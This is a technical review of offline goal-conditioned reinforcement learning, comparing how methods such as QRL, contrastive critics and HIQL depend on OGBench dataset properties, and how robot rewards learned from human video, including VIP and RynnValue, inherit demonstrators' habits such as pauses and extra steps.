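The theorems for QRL and TMD guarantee optimal distances when their conditions hold exactly, but training enforces those conditions only approximately. QRL's practical version limits the average squared excess over all recorded steps to ε², so the excess can be much larger on a rare step than on a common one. If a step makes up a share p of the data, its excess can be as large as ε/√p, which is more than three steps when ε = 0.1 and p = 0.001. The learned distance then depends again on how many travelers went from B to G.

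TMD has a similar problem because the contrastive loss keeps its full weight throughout training. This loss pushes the estimate for "short" toward 1.820, while the other two losses push it toward 0.211. How far the estimate moves from 1.820 toward 0.211 depends on ζ.

Even a small remnant of the behavior distance can make the agent choose the longer route. TMD's experiments used γ = 0.995, at which each step adds only 0.005 to the distance. The surplus of 1.609 from the travelers' habits at B then equals 321 steps. If training removed 99% of it, "short" would still have a surplus of about three steps, more than its real advantage of one. TMD would have to remove more than 99.7% of the surplus before the agent took the short road. Such errors may not change the choice when routes differ greatly in length, which may be why these methods do well in mazes where the only alternative to a good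 route is a very long one or none at all.

Success rates don't measure how close the learned distances are to the optimal ones. The offline agents of CMD, TMD and MQE also imitate the recorded actions to some extent, so whether an agent succeeds may not reflect whether its distances are right. For TMD and MQE, the researchers tuned the strength of the imitation for each environment. Only the MountainCar test compared the learned distances with the true values throughout the environment.

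## How much the quality of data collection matters in experiments

Success rates depend on the recordings as well as the method. In one maze, the same contrastive method reaches the goal in 83% of attempts after training on long recordings and in 11% after training on short ones. Attributing this gap to "data quality" is imprecise, because the term covers several properties of a dataset, and each affects a behavior value differently.

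### Five properties of a dataset

Coverage matters for every method. If the data doesn't include an action, a critic's score for it is arbitrary and behavioral cloning has no example to copy. QRL treats a transition missing from the data as impossible.

The collectors' *skill* matters most to methods that average over the collectors' behavior. Suppose every collector in the two-road network wants to reach G, but one in ten takes the wrong exit at B. These methods then value "short" at 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, no more than "long". A TD critic evaluating an agent that always finishes still values "short" at 0.90, and QRL still estimates that G is two steps away.

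The length of the recordings limits which goals can serve as positive examples. If every recording is 200 steps long, a state 300 steps away is never a positive example. Cloning has the same limit, but TD and quasimetric methods can overcome it by joining recordings.

Noise in the actions fills gaps in coverage, but it can make actions harder for a behavior critic to rank. If the collecting policy corrects each noisy action at the next step, it ends up in much the same place whichever action it took. The actions then have almost equal values under that policy, and a small error in the critic can reverse their order.

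The *mix of goals* lowered "short" to 0.18. In theory, this mix doesn't affect QRL or a TD critic that evaluates the agent's own policy.

| Property of the data | Monte Carlo contrastive critic | TD critic for the agent's own policy | QRL | Cloning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing actions or places | Arbitrary scores | Arbitrary scores that can spread | Gaps look like walls | Nothing to copy |
| Clumsy collectors | Lower values, perhaps in the wrong order | Little effect if someone acted well | Little effect if someone acted well | Copies some mistakes |
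| Short recordings | No positives for distant goals | Can join recordings | Can join recordings | No examples for distant goals |
| Noisy actions | Fewer gaps, smaller differences between actions | Fewer gaps | Fewer gaps | Fewer gaps, worse examples |
| Many destinations | Averages over them | No effect in theory | No effect in theory | Weights actions by the averaged values |

CMD and TMD also train on recorded futures, so they fall between the contrastive critic and QRL.

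### Navigate, stitch and explore

Park and colleagues built OGBench so that researchers can change how the data are collected while the task stays the same. In the mazes, a trained controller moves a simulated body (a point, a four-legged ant or a humanoid) in a given direction, and a second program picks the directions. This setup produces three types of dataset:

- In *navigate* data, the body travels to one random goal after another. An ant recording in the medium or large maze lasts 1,000 steps.
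- In *stitch* data, each recording is a single trip of at most four maze cells. An ant recording lasts 200 steps, and an agent may have to combine up to eight of them to complete a test.
- In *explore* data, the body gets a new random direction every ten steps, with five times as much action noise as in the other ant datasets.

The tests are the same for all three types, with five start-goal pairs in each maze. The table gives success rates in percent, first with navigate data and then with stitch data. The last row averages over all nine combinations of three bodies and three maze sizes.

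| Maze | Contrastive | QRL | GCIQL | HIQL | Cloning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| pointmaze-large | 39 → 0 | 86 → 84 | 34 → 31 | 58 → 13 | 29 → 7 |
| antmaze-medium | 95 → 53 | 88 → 59 | 71 → 29 | 96 → 94 | 29 → 45 |
| antmaze-large | 83 → 11 | 75 → 18 | 34 → 7 | 91 → 67 | 24 → 3 |
| antmaze-giant | 16 → 0 | 14 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 65 → 2 | 0 → 0 |
| humanoidmaze-medium | 60 → 36 | 21 → 18 | 27 → 12 | 89 → 88 | 8 → 29 |
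| humanoidmaze-large | 24 → 4 | 5 → 3 | 2 → 0 | 49 → 28 | 1 → 6 |
| Average of nine | 42 → 12 | 49 → 35 | 25 → 11 | 65 → 41 | 11 → 13 |

Contrastive learning loses 72% of its average success rate, more than any other method here. This fits the theory, but Park and colleagues seem to generalize too broadly when they conclude that methods which estimate optimal values are better at stitching than one-step methods. GCIQL is also designed to estimate optimal values, yet it loses 55%, and it scores below contrastive learning on the stitch data for both antmaze-large and humanoidmaze-medium. HIQL loses much less, but it differs from GCIQL in more than its values, since it also has a second policy that picks intermediate states to aim for.

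QRL's performance barely drops in pointmaze-large but collapses in antmaze-large, although the two mazes have the same layout. A point's position takes two numbers to describe and an ant's state takes 29, so recordings of ants, unlike those of points, seldom cross at nearly identical states. The difference may not be entirely due to the difficulty of joining recordings, because ants are also harder to control.

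Cloning does better on stitch data than on navigate data in the medium ant maze and in two of the humanoid mazes. With camera images as input, its score in the medium ant maze rises from 11% to 67%. The mix of goals probably explains the difference. Cloning treats a random later state of the same recording as the goal of each action. In navigate data, the ant may have visited several other places before it got to that state, so the action may have had nothing to do with reaching it. In stitch data, each recording has only one destination, and the later states lie on the way there. In the large maze, the lack of distant goals in stitch data seems to outweigh this advantage, at least for agents that don't use images.

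On explore data, contrastive learning scores 3% in the medium ant maze and 0% in the large one. The theory predicts a result like this, because when the direction changes at random every ten steps, one action has hardly any influence on where the ant will be a hundred steps later. The data still contain enough information to solve the task, since Yamada and colleagues' ReQRL reached 83% in the large maze using explore data.

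### What changes along with length

The navigate and stitch datasets for the large ant maze have the same number of steps, the same controller and the same noise, but their recordings differ in more than length. The stitch data has five times as many starting points, and each trip has one nearby destination. Park and colleagues also trained the policies differently. With navigate data, they trained the policy only on goals from later in the same recording. With stitch data, half the goals were random states from the whole dataset, including many that the critic was never trained on as positive examples for the current state.

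Recording length also affects the value estimates, because OGBench's critic uses the last recorded state as the positive example whenever a randomly drawn later time falls past the end of the recording. At γ = 0.99, averaged over all the steps in a recording, this happens to about 10% of draws from a 1,000-step recording and 43% from a 200-step one. The critic therefore learns from stitch data as if the ants usually stopped for good after a short trip. It assigns values that are too high to places where trips happened to end, and none to places the ants would have reached next.

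Cutting the navigate recordings into 200-step pieces would be a cleaner test. Coverage, noise and destinations would stay the same, so if the training settings did too, any drop would be due to the shorter recordings.

Explore data are even harder to compare with navigate data. The ant's explore recordings are noisier and half as long, but together they contain five times as many steps. For contrastive learning, the cloning term also has about a thirtieth of the weight it has on navigate data. The 3% could reflect any of these differences.

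Success rates also differ by large amounts for reasons other than better data collectors. In the medium maze with navigate data, contrastive learning succeeds in 95% of attempts with the ant but only 29% with the point, even though the point is a far simpler body. Park and colleagues list this as an open question. In the giant ant maze, the success rate with navigate data rises from 16% to 47% when the agent gets camera images instead of the ant's exact coordinates and joint angles. Park and colleagues' reimplementation of contrastive learning also scored about 25 points higher than the 2022 results on two of the older AntMaze datasets.

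### Changing only the noise

Two experiments varied the noise in the collectors' actions and kept the rest of the collection procedure fixed. In OGBench's simplest robot-arm task, moving one cube, success fell from 99% to 6% when Park and colleagues removed the noise from the expert's actions. Without noise, the expert never strays from its usual path, so the data contains no examples to guide an agent that drifts off that path.

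Park, Frans and colleagues (2024), in *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, ran a similar test with an ant maze and a robot hand that turns a pen. More noise generally helped there too, even though it made the recorded actions worse. They advise prioritizing coverage over skill when collecting data, especially around the states that a good policy would visit.

This advice may not fully apply to contrastive critics. The agents in the ant maze and pen tests used IQL, which is designed to estimate optimal values, and the 99% for the cube matches GCIQL's score on that dataset, where contrastive learning reaches only 38%. Methods designed to estimate optimal values can use the extra coverage without averaging over the extra mistakes, but a behavior critic's estimates reflect both.

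OGBench's manipulation datasets give some idea of how the two effects balance. In *play* data, a scripted arm follows a plan without reacting to what happens, and its noise is correlated from one step to the next. In *noisy* data, the script reacts at every step, and the noise is larger and independent across steps. The state doesn't include the play script's plan, so the plan is a hidden intention like those of the travelers at B.

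In *Three Steps at a Time*, Korniak, Dybek and colleagues (2026) ran contrastive learning on both types of data. Their only change was to use *chunks* of three consecutive actions, so the critic scores a chunk instead of a single action and the policy chooses three actions at once. The table lists the success rate on play data first, then on noisy data. In "cube" tasks, the robot moves one or two cubes. In "puzzle" tasks, it presses buttons that also switch their neighbors. The "scene" tasks use a drawer, a window and a cube.

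| Task | Contrastive, OGBench | Contrastive, 2026 | Contrastive with chunks, 2026 | GCIQL, OGBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cube-single | 19 / 38 | 74 / 86 | 81 / 74 | 68 / 99 |
| cube-double | 10 / 2 | 29 / 10 | 25 / 25 | 40 / 23 |
| puzzle-3x3 | 3 / 30 | 28 / 35 | 21 / 56 | 95 / 94 |
| puzzle-4x4 | 0 / 0 | 58 / 1 | 62 / 42 | 26 / 29 |
| scene | 19 / 1 | 33 / 17 | 54 / 30 | 51 / 26 |

Noisy data helps in some tasks and hurts in others. The clearest case of harm is puzzle-4x4, where the 2026 version without chunks drops from 58% on play data to 1% on noisy data. With chunks, it still reaches 42% on noisy data. According to Korniak and colleagues, a single action in noisy data often provides little information about what follows, and a sequence of actions provides more information about the goal.

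Chunks also change which value the critic estimates, as the two-road network shows. With chunks of two actions, "short, then finish" brings every traveler who took it to G in two steps, so its behavior value is 0.90. "Long, then go on" is worth 0.81. The critic now ranks the routes correctly because the choice at B is part of the action, and it averages only over what the travelers did afterward. Longer chunks would cover more choices, but fewer recordings would match each chunk. If the gate at B opened only on some days, the chunk would also bring back the error about the gate, since only travelers who knew it was open would have finished.

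### The critic or the actor

The scores for contrastive learning without chunks rose sharply between 2024 and 2026, although the datasets stayed the same. A likely reason is that the learned policy changed. In OGBench, it outputs one average action with a fixed spread. If the collectors grasped a cube equally often from the left and the right, the average may be a grasp that misses the cube. Korniak and colleagues use a flow policy, which can represent both grasps. Other settings may have changed too, but the rise in scores suggests that much of the weakness of contrastive learning on these tasks had little to do with behavior values.

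Park and colleagues studied the actor directly. They chose methods that finish training the critic before they derive a policy from it, so that they could combine each critic with three kinds of actor:

- *Weighted cloning* imitates recorded actions, with more weight on those that the critic scores above average.
- *Policy gradient with cloning* maximizes the critic's score plus a cloning term, as OGBench's contrastive agents do in the mazes.
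- *Sampling* draws several actions from an imitator and takes the one that the critic scores highest.

They also varied the amount of data separately for the critic and the actor, in more than 15,000 training runs over eight environments. The table gives average success rates in percent for an ant maze with many goals and for a simulated robot arm that works from camera images.

| Task and critic | Weighted cloning | Sampling | Policy gradient with cloning |
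|---|---|---|---|
| Ant maze, contrastive | 37 | 51 | 58 |
| Ant maze, IQL | 51 | 58 | 58 |
| Robot arm, contrastive | 13 | 15 | 16 |
| Robot arm, IQL | 23 | 14 | 20 |

In the ant maze, IQL beats the contrastive critic by 14 points when both use weighted cloning, but the two tie when both use policy gradient. Someone who had tested only weighted cloning might have attributed the gap to the difference between behavior values and optimal values. The recordings came from a noisy expert crossing the maze, much like navigate data, so the tie is weak evidence about how the two methods compare on short recordings.

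Weighted cloning leaves much of what the critic has learned unused. It can't choose an action outside the range of the recorded ones, and when it strongly favors high-scoring actions, a few examples dominate the training and the policy overfits. Policy gradient did about as well as weighted cloning or better in 15 of the 16 combinations of task and critic.

An actor can also fail in states that the recordings don't cover. Park and colleagues trained IQL agents offline, kept training them online, and compared their actions with an expert's. In many tasks, the agents got closer to the expert only in the states they reached themselves, not in the recorded states. The offline policies had apparently learned about as much as they could from the recorded states and were limited by how they acted elsewhere.

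This could explain part of the drop on stitch data. An agent on a long journey will eventually reach a state that no recording connects to its goal, and the actor then has to extrapolate even if the critic is right. In that case better critics would have little effect, though the 2026 results suggest that they have a larger one in long mazes.

### Better values on the same recordings

*Latent Representation Alignment for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Kang, Kim and Oh, 2026) examined the values that GCIVL, a TD method, learned from stitch data in the large ant maze. GCIVL gave high values to places that were close to the goal in a straight line, even when the way around the walls was long. This is the mistake from the example of M₁ and M₂, where a network joins two recordings across a wall. The mistake was reduced when GCIVL used a quasimetric network instead of an ordinary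 one. QRL, which normally uses a quasimetric network, failed to learn usable values with an ordinary one. The type of network therefore mattered more here than the training objective.

Latent-Aligned Value Learning (LAVL) defines the value as the negative distance between a learned vector for the state and one for the goal. Separate networks produce these vectors, so the distance doesn't have to obey the triangle inequality. LAVL trains the values by temporal-difference (TD) learning, with a loss that pulls them toward the best recorded outcomes, and penalizes sudden jumps in value between consecutive states. Like HIQL, it has a two-level policy.

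Over the same nine mazes, LAVL averages 89% on navigate data and 88% on stitch data. Kang and colleagues report this as a relative loss of 1.1%, compared with 36.9% for HIQL. The unrounded averages give LAVL a loss of about 1.7%, which is still small. In antmaze-large, LAVL drops from 93% to 92%, while contrastive learning drops from 83% to 11%. Short recordings evidently contain nearly everything an agent needs to cross these mazes, and most of the loss in the earlier comparisons came from how the methods used the recordings.

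An ablation by Kang and colleagues helps separate the critic's effect from the actor's. They kept HIQL's training procedure for the policies but replaced the values it uses to pick intermediate goals. In two mazes, the success rate rose from nearly zero to over 80%. The better values caused this gain, though they might have helped less without the two-level policy. Because LAVL changes the network, the smoothness penalty and the policy structure together, we also can't infer from its results how a contrastive critic would do with the same improvements.

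LAVL had the best or joint-best score on 20 of the 22 datasets in its comparison. The exceptions were the two larger humanoid mazes with navigate data, where OTA, another extension of HIQL, reached 83% and 92%. In October 2026, ReQRL also scored higher than LAVL on humanoidmaze-large-stitch (89% against 72%). On mazes, these methods have thus mostly closed the large gaps that OGBench revealed in 2024, but the gaps remain for contrastive learning in its original form. TMD, which adds quasimetric corrections to contrastive learning, reached 37% on antmaze-large-stitch.

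Results on manipulation tasks are weaker. LAVL scores 88% on the play data for "scene" but only 11% with three cubes, where the 2026 contrastive agent without chunks scores 12%. With four cubes, every method in OGBench and in the 2026 contrastive study scores 0% from exact states. From camera images, the best score in OGBench is HIQL's 14%.

### Recordings from robots

Contrastive learning has also worked on a real robot. In their work on stabilizing contrastive learning for robots, Zheng and colleagues trained a WidowX arm on recordings of household tasks, then specified each new task with a single image of the desired result. They used the TD form of the loss, so the arm's performance isn't evidence about Monte Carlo behavior values.

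In simulated tests on fixed recordings, results depended heavily on the network's size and initial weights. On a drawer task, a small image network reached 81% success and a much larger one 28%. Starting the last layer with extremely small weights gave 82%, compared with 33% for a more usual choice. Either change had a larger effect than most of the differences between navigate and stitch data.

In their study of actors, Park and colleagues used a robot-arm dataset that Zheng and colleagues had used before. With the contrastive critic, the choice of actor made a difference of only three points on that dataset, compared with 21 in the ant maze. When the inputs are camera images, the network's image processing may limit success before the actor or the collectors' habits do.

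## Rewards learned from human video and the habits they carry

There is far more video of people doing household tasks than of robots doing them. Human video contains no robot actions, so a robot can't learn from it which action to take. But the robot can learn to judge how close a scene is to the completed task, and use this as a reward for its own attempts. The reward then depends on how the people in the videos worked, including the order in which they did things and where they stopped.

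### From a goal image to a reward

A *similarity reward* starts with an encoder, a network that turns each image into a list of numbers. Researchers train the encoder on video and then usually leave it unchanged. The user supplies a goal image g, such as a cup on a shelf. The value of the current image o is the negative distance between the two lists,

V(o) = −‖φ(o) − φ(g)‖,

where φ is the encoder. The reward for a step is V(next image) − V(current image), so the robot earns 1 if a step reduces the distance from 12 to 11, and loses 1 if the distance grows back to 12.

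This works only if the distance reflects how much work remains. Encoders built for other purposes, such as recognizing objects, tend to produce poor rewards. *Towards Universal Visual Reward and Representation via Value-Implicit Pre-Training* (Ma, Sodhani and colleagues, 2022) introduced VIP, a method that trains an encoder to track progress. The encoder learned from about 72,000 clips from Ego4D, a collection of first-person videos of everyday activities.

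### How VIP learns without action labels

VIP starts from an offline goal-reaching problem in which the agent is a person. The reward is −1 at every step until the goal and 0 at the goal, and the problem is to find the policy over human actions that maximizes

expected discounted reward − KL(the policy's visits, the recorded visits).

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence term grows as the policy's images and actions differ more from those in the videos. The resulting policy is therefore faster than the average person but still close to what people did.

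Nobody recorded the people's actions, so this problem can't be solved directly. But it has a *dual*, a second problem in which each constraint of the original becomes a variable. The constraint here is that a policy can be at an image only as often as it arrives there, and the matching variable is the image's value. If every action has one certain result, the dual is to find the V that minimizes

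(1 − γ) × [ average V(first image) ] + log [ average of e^(r + γV(next image) − V(current image)) ].

This expression contains no actions and needs only pairs of consecutive frames. The exponent is the amount by which a recorded step turned out better than V predicted, so the exponential gives the best steps the most influence. In principle, VIP can therefore learn values for a better policy than the one in the videos without action labels.

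In the trained version, the negative distance takes the place of V. Writing d for the distance to the goal image, the encoder learns to minimize

(1 − γ) × d(first) + log [ average of e^(1 + γ d(next) − d(current)) ].

The goal is the last frame of a randomly chosen stretch of video. The first term of VIP's loss pulls the opening frame toward the goal. The second penalizes any frame that isn't about one step farther from the goal than the next frame, so earlier frames end up farther away. Ma and colleagues interpret this as contrastive learning, with the first frame as the positive example and the frames in between as negatives. Ordinary time-contrastive learning instead pulls neighboring frames together and pushes distant ones apart. If every step satisfied the second term exactly, a frame K steps from the goal would have a distance of (1 − γ^K)/(1 − γ). At VIP's γ of 0.98, the distance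 would be 1 for one step, 1.98 for two and 22.7 for thirty.

The exponent in the trained loss has the opposite sign from the one in the dual. Ma and colleagues assume that the minimization over V is already complete, then choose the encoder that maximizes the result. But the encoder also determines V, so training never carries out the minimization. The sign matters when people starting from the same image reach the goal quickly in some videos and slowly in others. If the next frame is five units farther from the goal in the slow videos, the dual gives the quick ones about 134 times as much weight (e^(0.98 × 5)), and the trained loss does the reverse. The trained distance therefore reflects the slower people in the data more heavily, whereas the dual's value is that of an improved policy close to the data.

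A further proof shows that distances shrink at every step along an optimal path, assuming the learned distance already equals the optimal value. Ma and colleagues apply this result to human videos, arguing that people are nearly optimal at reaching their goals.

VIP is less affected than contrastive critics by the mixture of destinations in the data, because each goal comes from the same clip as the frames that lead to it. Clips that end elsewhere enter training only through three extra pairs of frames per stretch of video. VIP mainly learns from people how they get to a goal and how long they take.

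Ma and colleagues also trained the same encoder with squared TD errors, which gives the value of the behavior of the people in the videos. This simple version did better than every earlier encoder on the easier half of their simulated kitchen tasks, but much worse than VIP on the harder half. They attribute the gap on the harder tasks to the lack of a link between the first and last frames.

On a real robot arm, they used the reward to weight about 20 demonstrations per task, so that the robot copied high-reward actions more closely. The table gives the success rate over ten attempts, in percent. R3M is an earlier encoder trained on the same videos with ordinary time-contrastive learning and text descriptions.

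| Task | VIP, weighted | VIP, plain imitation | R3M, weighted | R3M, plain imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close a drawer | 100 | 50 | 80 | 10 |
| Push a bottle | 90 | 50 | 70 | 50 |
| Place a toy melon | 60 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Fold a towel | 90 | 20 | 0 | 0 |

The reward contained useful information about progress. But weighting demonstrations relies on it only lightly, since the robot still imitates actions that someone demonstrated for that task.

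### The cup that people wipe

Suppose everyone in the videos takes 2 seconds to pick up a cup, 4 to wipe it and 2 to carry it to a shelf. Halfway to the shelf, everyone also stops for 6 seconds to read a message. The camera records one frame per second, and the learned distance is the average number of seconds left until the cup reaches the shelf, without discounting. The halfway image appears in seven frames, with from 7 down to 1 seconds left, so its learned distance is 4 seconds.

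| Image | Distance without the pause | Reward for getting there | Distance with the pause | Reward for getting there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cup on the table | 8 | | 14 | |
| In hand, unwiped | 6 | 2 | 12 | 2 |
| In hand, wiped | 2 | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| Halfway to the shelf | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| On the shelf | 0 | 1 | 0 | 4 |

A robot that wipes the cup earns a reward of 4, although the user asked only for a cup on the shelf. The size of the reward depends on how long people spent wiping, not on how dirty the cup was.

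When people pause to read messages on their phones, the robot doesn't learn to pause, because standing still leaves the image unchanged and gets no reward. But the pause raises the reward for carrying from 2 to 8 and reduces wiping's share of the total from half to less than a third. A robot that weights demonstrations by this reward would emphasize the carrying movements over the rest.

Nobody in the videos carried an unwiped cup to the shelf, so the data don't determine the distance of that scene. Whether the robot wipes the cup therefore depends on how the encoder treats that scene. If the encoder responds mainly to the cup's position, an unwiped cup halfway to the shelf has a distance of 4, and the robot gets a reward of 8 in one second by skipping the wipe. If it responds mainly to whether the cup is wiped, the distance stays near 12 and the robot makes progress only by wiping.

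### When a difference of values is harmless

A theorem that Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 seems to offer protection against such errors. Take any task reward, and let Φ, the *potential*, be any function of the state. *Potential-based shaping* adds γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) to the reward at every step. Over a whole run, the additions come to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = −Φ(s₀),

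because every potential after the first appears once with a plus and once with a minus. All policies start from the same state, so shaping changes all their returns by the same amount and the best policy stays the best. This is true even if Φ is badly wrong. A potential that rewards wiping might speed up learning or slow it down, but it can't make wiping part of the best policy for a task that doesn't need it.

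The protection comes from the task reward. Without it, every policy has a return of −Φ(s₀), so all policies tie.

The similarity reward has no separate task reward, but it isn't pure shaping either, because it lacks the factor γ. Ma and colleagues split it into two parts:

V(next) − V(current) = (1 − γ)V(next) + [γV(next) − V(current)].

The bracket is a shaping term, and they conclude that it preserves the optimal policy. That holds only for the policy that is optimal for the rest of the reward, (1 − γ)V(next), which is the learned value multiplied by a constant. A robot that maximizes this reward keeps its learned distance to the goal image as small as possible over the discounted future. If people's habits distort that distance, they also change the robot's objective.

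In the cup example, let γ be 0.9 per second, and suppose the robot starts with an unwiped cup in its hand. Suppose also that the distance stays at 12 while the robot carries an unwiped cup, and let y be the distance between an unwiped cup on the shelf and the goal image. Going straight to the shelf gives a distance of 12 for one second and y from then on, for a discounted total of 12 + 9y. Wiping first gives distances of 11, 10, 9, 8, 4 and then 0, for a discounted total of 35.7. The robot therefore wipes first if y is greater than about 2.6. If the user instead rewarded every second that the cup was on the shelf and used the learned distance only for shaping, going straight to the shelf would be best for any y.

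Short planning horizons add a problem. In Ma and colleagues' simulations, a planner compared sequences of 12 actions by their total reward. The distances at intermediate steps cancel out in that total, so only the last image of each sequence affects the comparison. A robot that can't reach the shelf within 12 actions will choose whichever intermediate scene people tended to be in shortly before they finished, such as holding a wiped cup.

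With this planner, VIP solved about 30% of the simulated tasks, and 44% when the planner compared more sequences. Several other encoders did worse with more search, because the planner found images that scored well but didn't bring the task closer to completion.

### Values for many intentions

Ghosh, Bhateja and Levine (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning from Passive Data via Latent Intentions*, group VIP with methods that model the policy behind the data. Their alternative is the intention-conditioned value function (ICVF), V(s, g, z). It gives the expected discounted number of visits to state g by an agent that starts in s and acts optimally for intention z, where each intention is a state to reach. The ICVF therefore describes the best policy for z rather than the policy behind the data, and researchers can vary the intention, which is hidden in the recordings.

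The videos don't show anyone's intentions, so the method infers which steps served which intention. For every recorded step from s to s′ and every candidate z, it computes

A = reward for z at s + γV(s′, z, z) − V(s, z, z).

If A is positive, the step brought the agent closer to z than expected. Training gives such steps a weight of α and all others a weight of 1 − α. With α = 0.9, a helpful step counts nine times as much as an unhelpful one.

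Applying this weighting to travel times removes most of the pause from the cup example, even though everyone paused. After six of the seven halfway frames, the next frame shows the same scene, and after the seventh, the cup reaches the shelf. If that last step counts nine times as much as each idle step, the travel time from the halfway image to the goal falls from 4 seconds to 1.7, and the travel time from the unwiped cup in hand falls from 12 seconds to 6.7.

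Wiping is harder to remove because it changes the scene, and the videos show no other way to reach the shelf. If one person in ten had gone straight there in 2 seconds while the rest took 12, the average distance from "in hand, unwiped" would be 0.9 × 12 + 0.1 × 2 = 11 seconds. The intention-weighted estimate would be about 4.3 seconds, and it would approach 2 as α approached one.

Like QRL, the method is too optimistic when outcomes are random, because it evaluates each step using a single recorded outcome. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge this bias but report that it caused little trouble in their experiments.

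The ICVF is used to train features rather than to supply a reward. In a test on ant mazes, features were trained on a million recorded frames with the actions and rewards removed, and IQL was then run on a smaller dataset with actions and true rewards. On the four datasets, success rates were 66%, 75%, 32% and 35% with ICVF features, and 57%, 42%, 6% and 29% with contrastive features. In a block-moving game, VIP and contrastive features helped when the videos showed the same kind of agent, but only ICVF features worked when the videos showed agents with other bodies.

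Bhateja, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Robotic Offline RL from Internet Videos via Value-Function Pre-Training*, applied the ICVF to human video and a real robot arm. Their system, V-PTR, has three phases:

1. It trains an ICVF on Ego4D. The values at this stage belong to people who act optimally for an intention.
2. It keeps the image encoder and trains a Q-function on 150,000 recorded robot steps with actions and task rewards. These values belong to the robot's own learned policy.
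3. It fine-tunes on ten demonstrations of the new task.

Since the reward comes from the robot's task, human habits can affect the robot only through the features it starts training with. A robot trained this way to shelve cups would have no lasting incentive to wipe.

The table shows successful attempts on a WidowX arm. The version without video skips the first phase.

| Test | V-PTR | VIP encoder, same robot training | No human video | V-PTR without the robot phase |
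|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four pick-and-place tasks | 24 of 48 | 2 of 48 | 5 of 48 | 7 of 48 |
| Same tasks with unfamiliar clutter | 20 of 48 | 4 of 48 | 1 of 48 | 6 of 48 |

Two other tasks also included a robot that used VIP's distance as a reward. It opened a microwave in 0 of 12 attempts, compared with 5 for V-PTR, and swept beans in 2 of 12, compared with 6. These results don't isolate the effect of the choice of policy, because the two encoders also differ in their training losses, and the VIP-rewarded robot learned by weighted imitation instead of Q-learning. On objects not seen in training, V-PTR and the VIP encoder with Q-learning each succeeded in 3 of 9 attempts.

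### Timestamps as targets

By September 2026, researchers were training such models on far more data. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained RynnValue on over 7,000 hours of recordings, mostly of real and simulated robots. First-person human demonstrations make up about a fifth of the episodes. Given an instruction and a series of images, RynnValue predicts how many seconds remain in the task. The training target for each image is the time until a completion point, which the researchers adjust when a recording continues after the task is complete.

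The model therefore learns how much longer whoever controlled the recorded arm or hand would take. In the cup videos, the targets for the halfway image would range from 7 down to 1, and the best average prediction would be 4.

Timestamps also allow shortcuts. If the images are always in order and evenly spaced, a model can predict the time left from an image's place in the series without using what the image shows. To counter this, RynnValue's training picks frames at irregular times, shuffles their order, and prevents the prediction for one image from drawing on the predictions for others. Huang, Zhang and colleagues measured how each step affected the model's ranking of failed, mediocre and successful runs. They used Kendall's τ, which is 1 for perfect agreement between two rankings and 0 for none.

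| Version | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|
| Full model | 0.704 |
| Without shuffling | 0.159 |
| With evenly spaced frames | 0.207 |
| Without separated predictions | 0.611 |

These measures make the model respond to the images, but they can't remove habits from the targets. For example, shuffling doesn't change the number of seconds left for a frame from the middle of a pause.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues obtain a reward by using the negative predicted time as a shaping potential. On four two-armed robot tasks that were not in the training data, this gave a success rate of 72.5% when the robot learned online, compared with 52.5% for the strongest alternative, and 82.5% when it learned offline, compared with 63.8%. Without any reward training, using the model to filter poor segments out of demonstrations raised success from 35.0% to 42.5%, and using it to choose among actions proposed by a fixed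 policy raised success from 67.5% to 80.0%.

In their November 2026 survey of 114 reward models, *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, Liang, Lin and colleagues point out that an expected return depends on the policy that continues the execution. Their example is RECAP, a training recipe for a robot model, whose values are those of the policy that collected its data. For RynnValue, they note that the demonstrators' speed, their pauses and the chosen completion point all affect the targets. If the demonstrators work more slowly, the time left increases even though the task is in the same state.

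Liang and colleagues also compare how different kinds of model score a necessary detour, such as stepping back to get a better grip. The detour can count as lost progress if progress is measured by distance to a goal image. A model trained on time can score it as progress because demonstrators did it on the way to the goal, whether or not it was necessary. The cup's wipe is a detour of this kind.

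### Measured effects and inferred ones

None of these robot studies recorded the same task with and without a habit, such as wiping, and then compared the robots. The effects of the wipe and the pause in the cup example follow from the formulas, but no one has measured their size on a real robot. Several experiments come close to measuring the demonstrators' influence.

In an ablation, Ghosh and colleagues trained their features on the same ant-maze recordings but modeled only the behavior policy instead of many intentions. Performance fell in the large mazes but not in the medium ones. Because the recordings stayed the same, the difference comes from whose values the features represent. They hypothesize that behavior values miss long-range structure in complex environments.

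Liang and colleagues tested 27 models on 1,117 videos of real robots, including runs in which the robot lost progress or never finished, so that elapsed time and the state of the task diverged. For nearly two thirds of the models, the scores followed elapsed time more closely than the task state in most of these runs. The smaller version of RynnValue detected 51% of the moments when the task state got worse, but only 15% of the setbacks it signaled were real. The survey links this weakness to training on time labels from successful demonstrations, which treat every passing second as progress. That link is plausible but inferred, since the models also differ in size, inputs and training data.

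The clearest experiment on data collection is in navigation. *VLD* (Milikic, Patel and Frey, 2025) trained a network to predict how many steps separate a camera image from a goal image, and varied only the training videos: simulated shortest paths to an object, real-world recordings (mostly of people walking), or both. The table again uses Kendall's τ to measure how well the predicted distances ordered the last 50 steps of new trajectories. The last row is VIP, retrained for navigation.

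| Training | Simulated homes | Walking videos | Robot recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated shortest paths | 0.71 | 0.44 | 0.58 |
| Real-world recordings | 0.07 | 0.23 | 0.16 |
| Both | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| VIP for navigation | 0.45 | 0.32 | 0.46 |

The network trained only on real-world walking videos predicted almost the same distance for every image, and it failed even on new walking videos. Milikic and colleagues attribute this to the walkers, who often weren't heading for the place where the video ended. The failure is a measured effect of the choice of videos, but this explanation is again an inference, because the walking videos and the simulated paths also differ in their images and camera movements. Adding the walking videos to the simulated paths still raised the score on walking videos from 0.44 to 0.69.

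The training objective had a smaller, separately measured effect. The network also outputs a confidence, which gives uncertain pairs of images less weight in training. Training this way ordered images better than plain squared error in five of six simulated settings and equally well in the sixth. The gap between VLD and VIP is less informative because VLD's network compares the two images in detail, while VIP measures only the distance between their embeddings.

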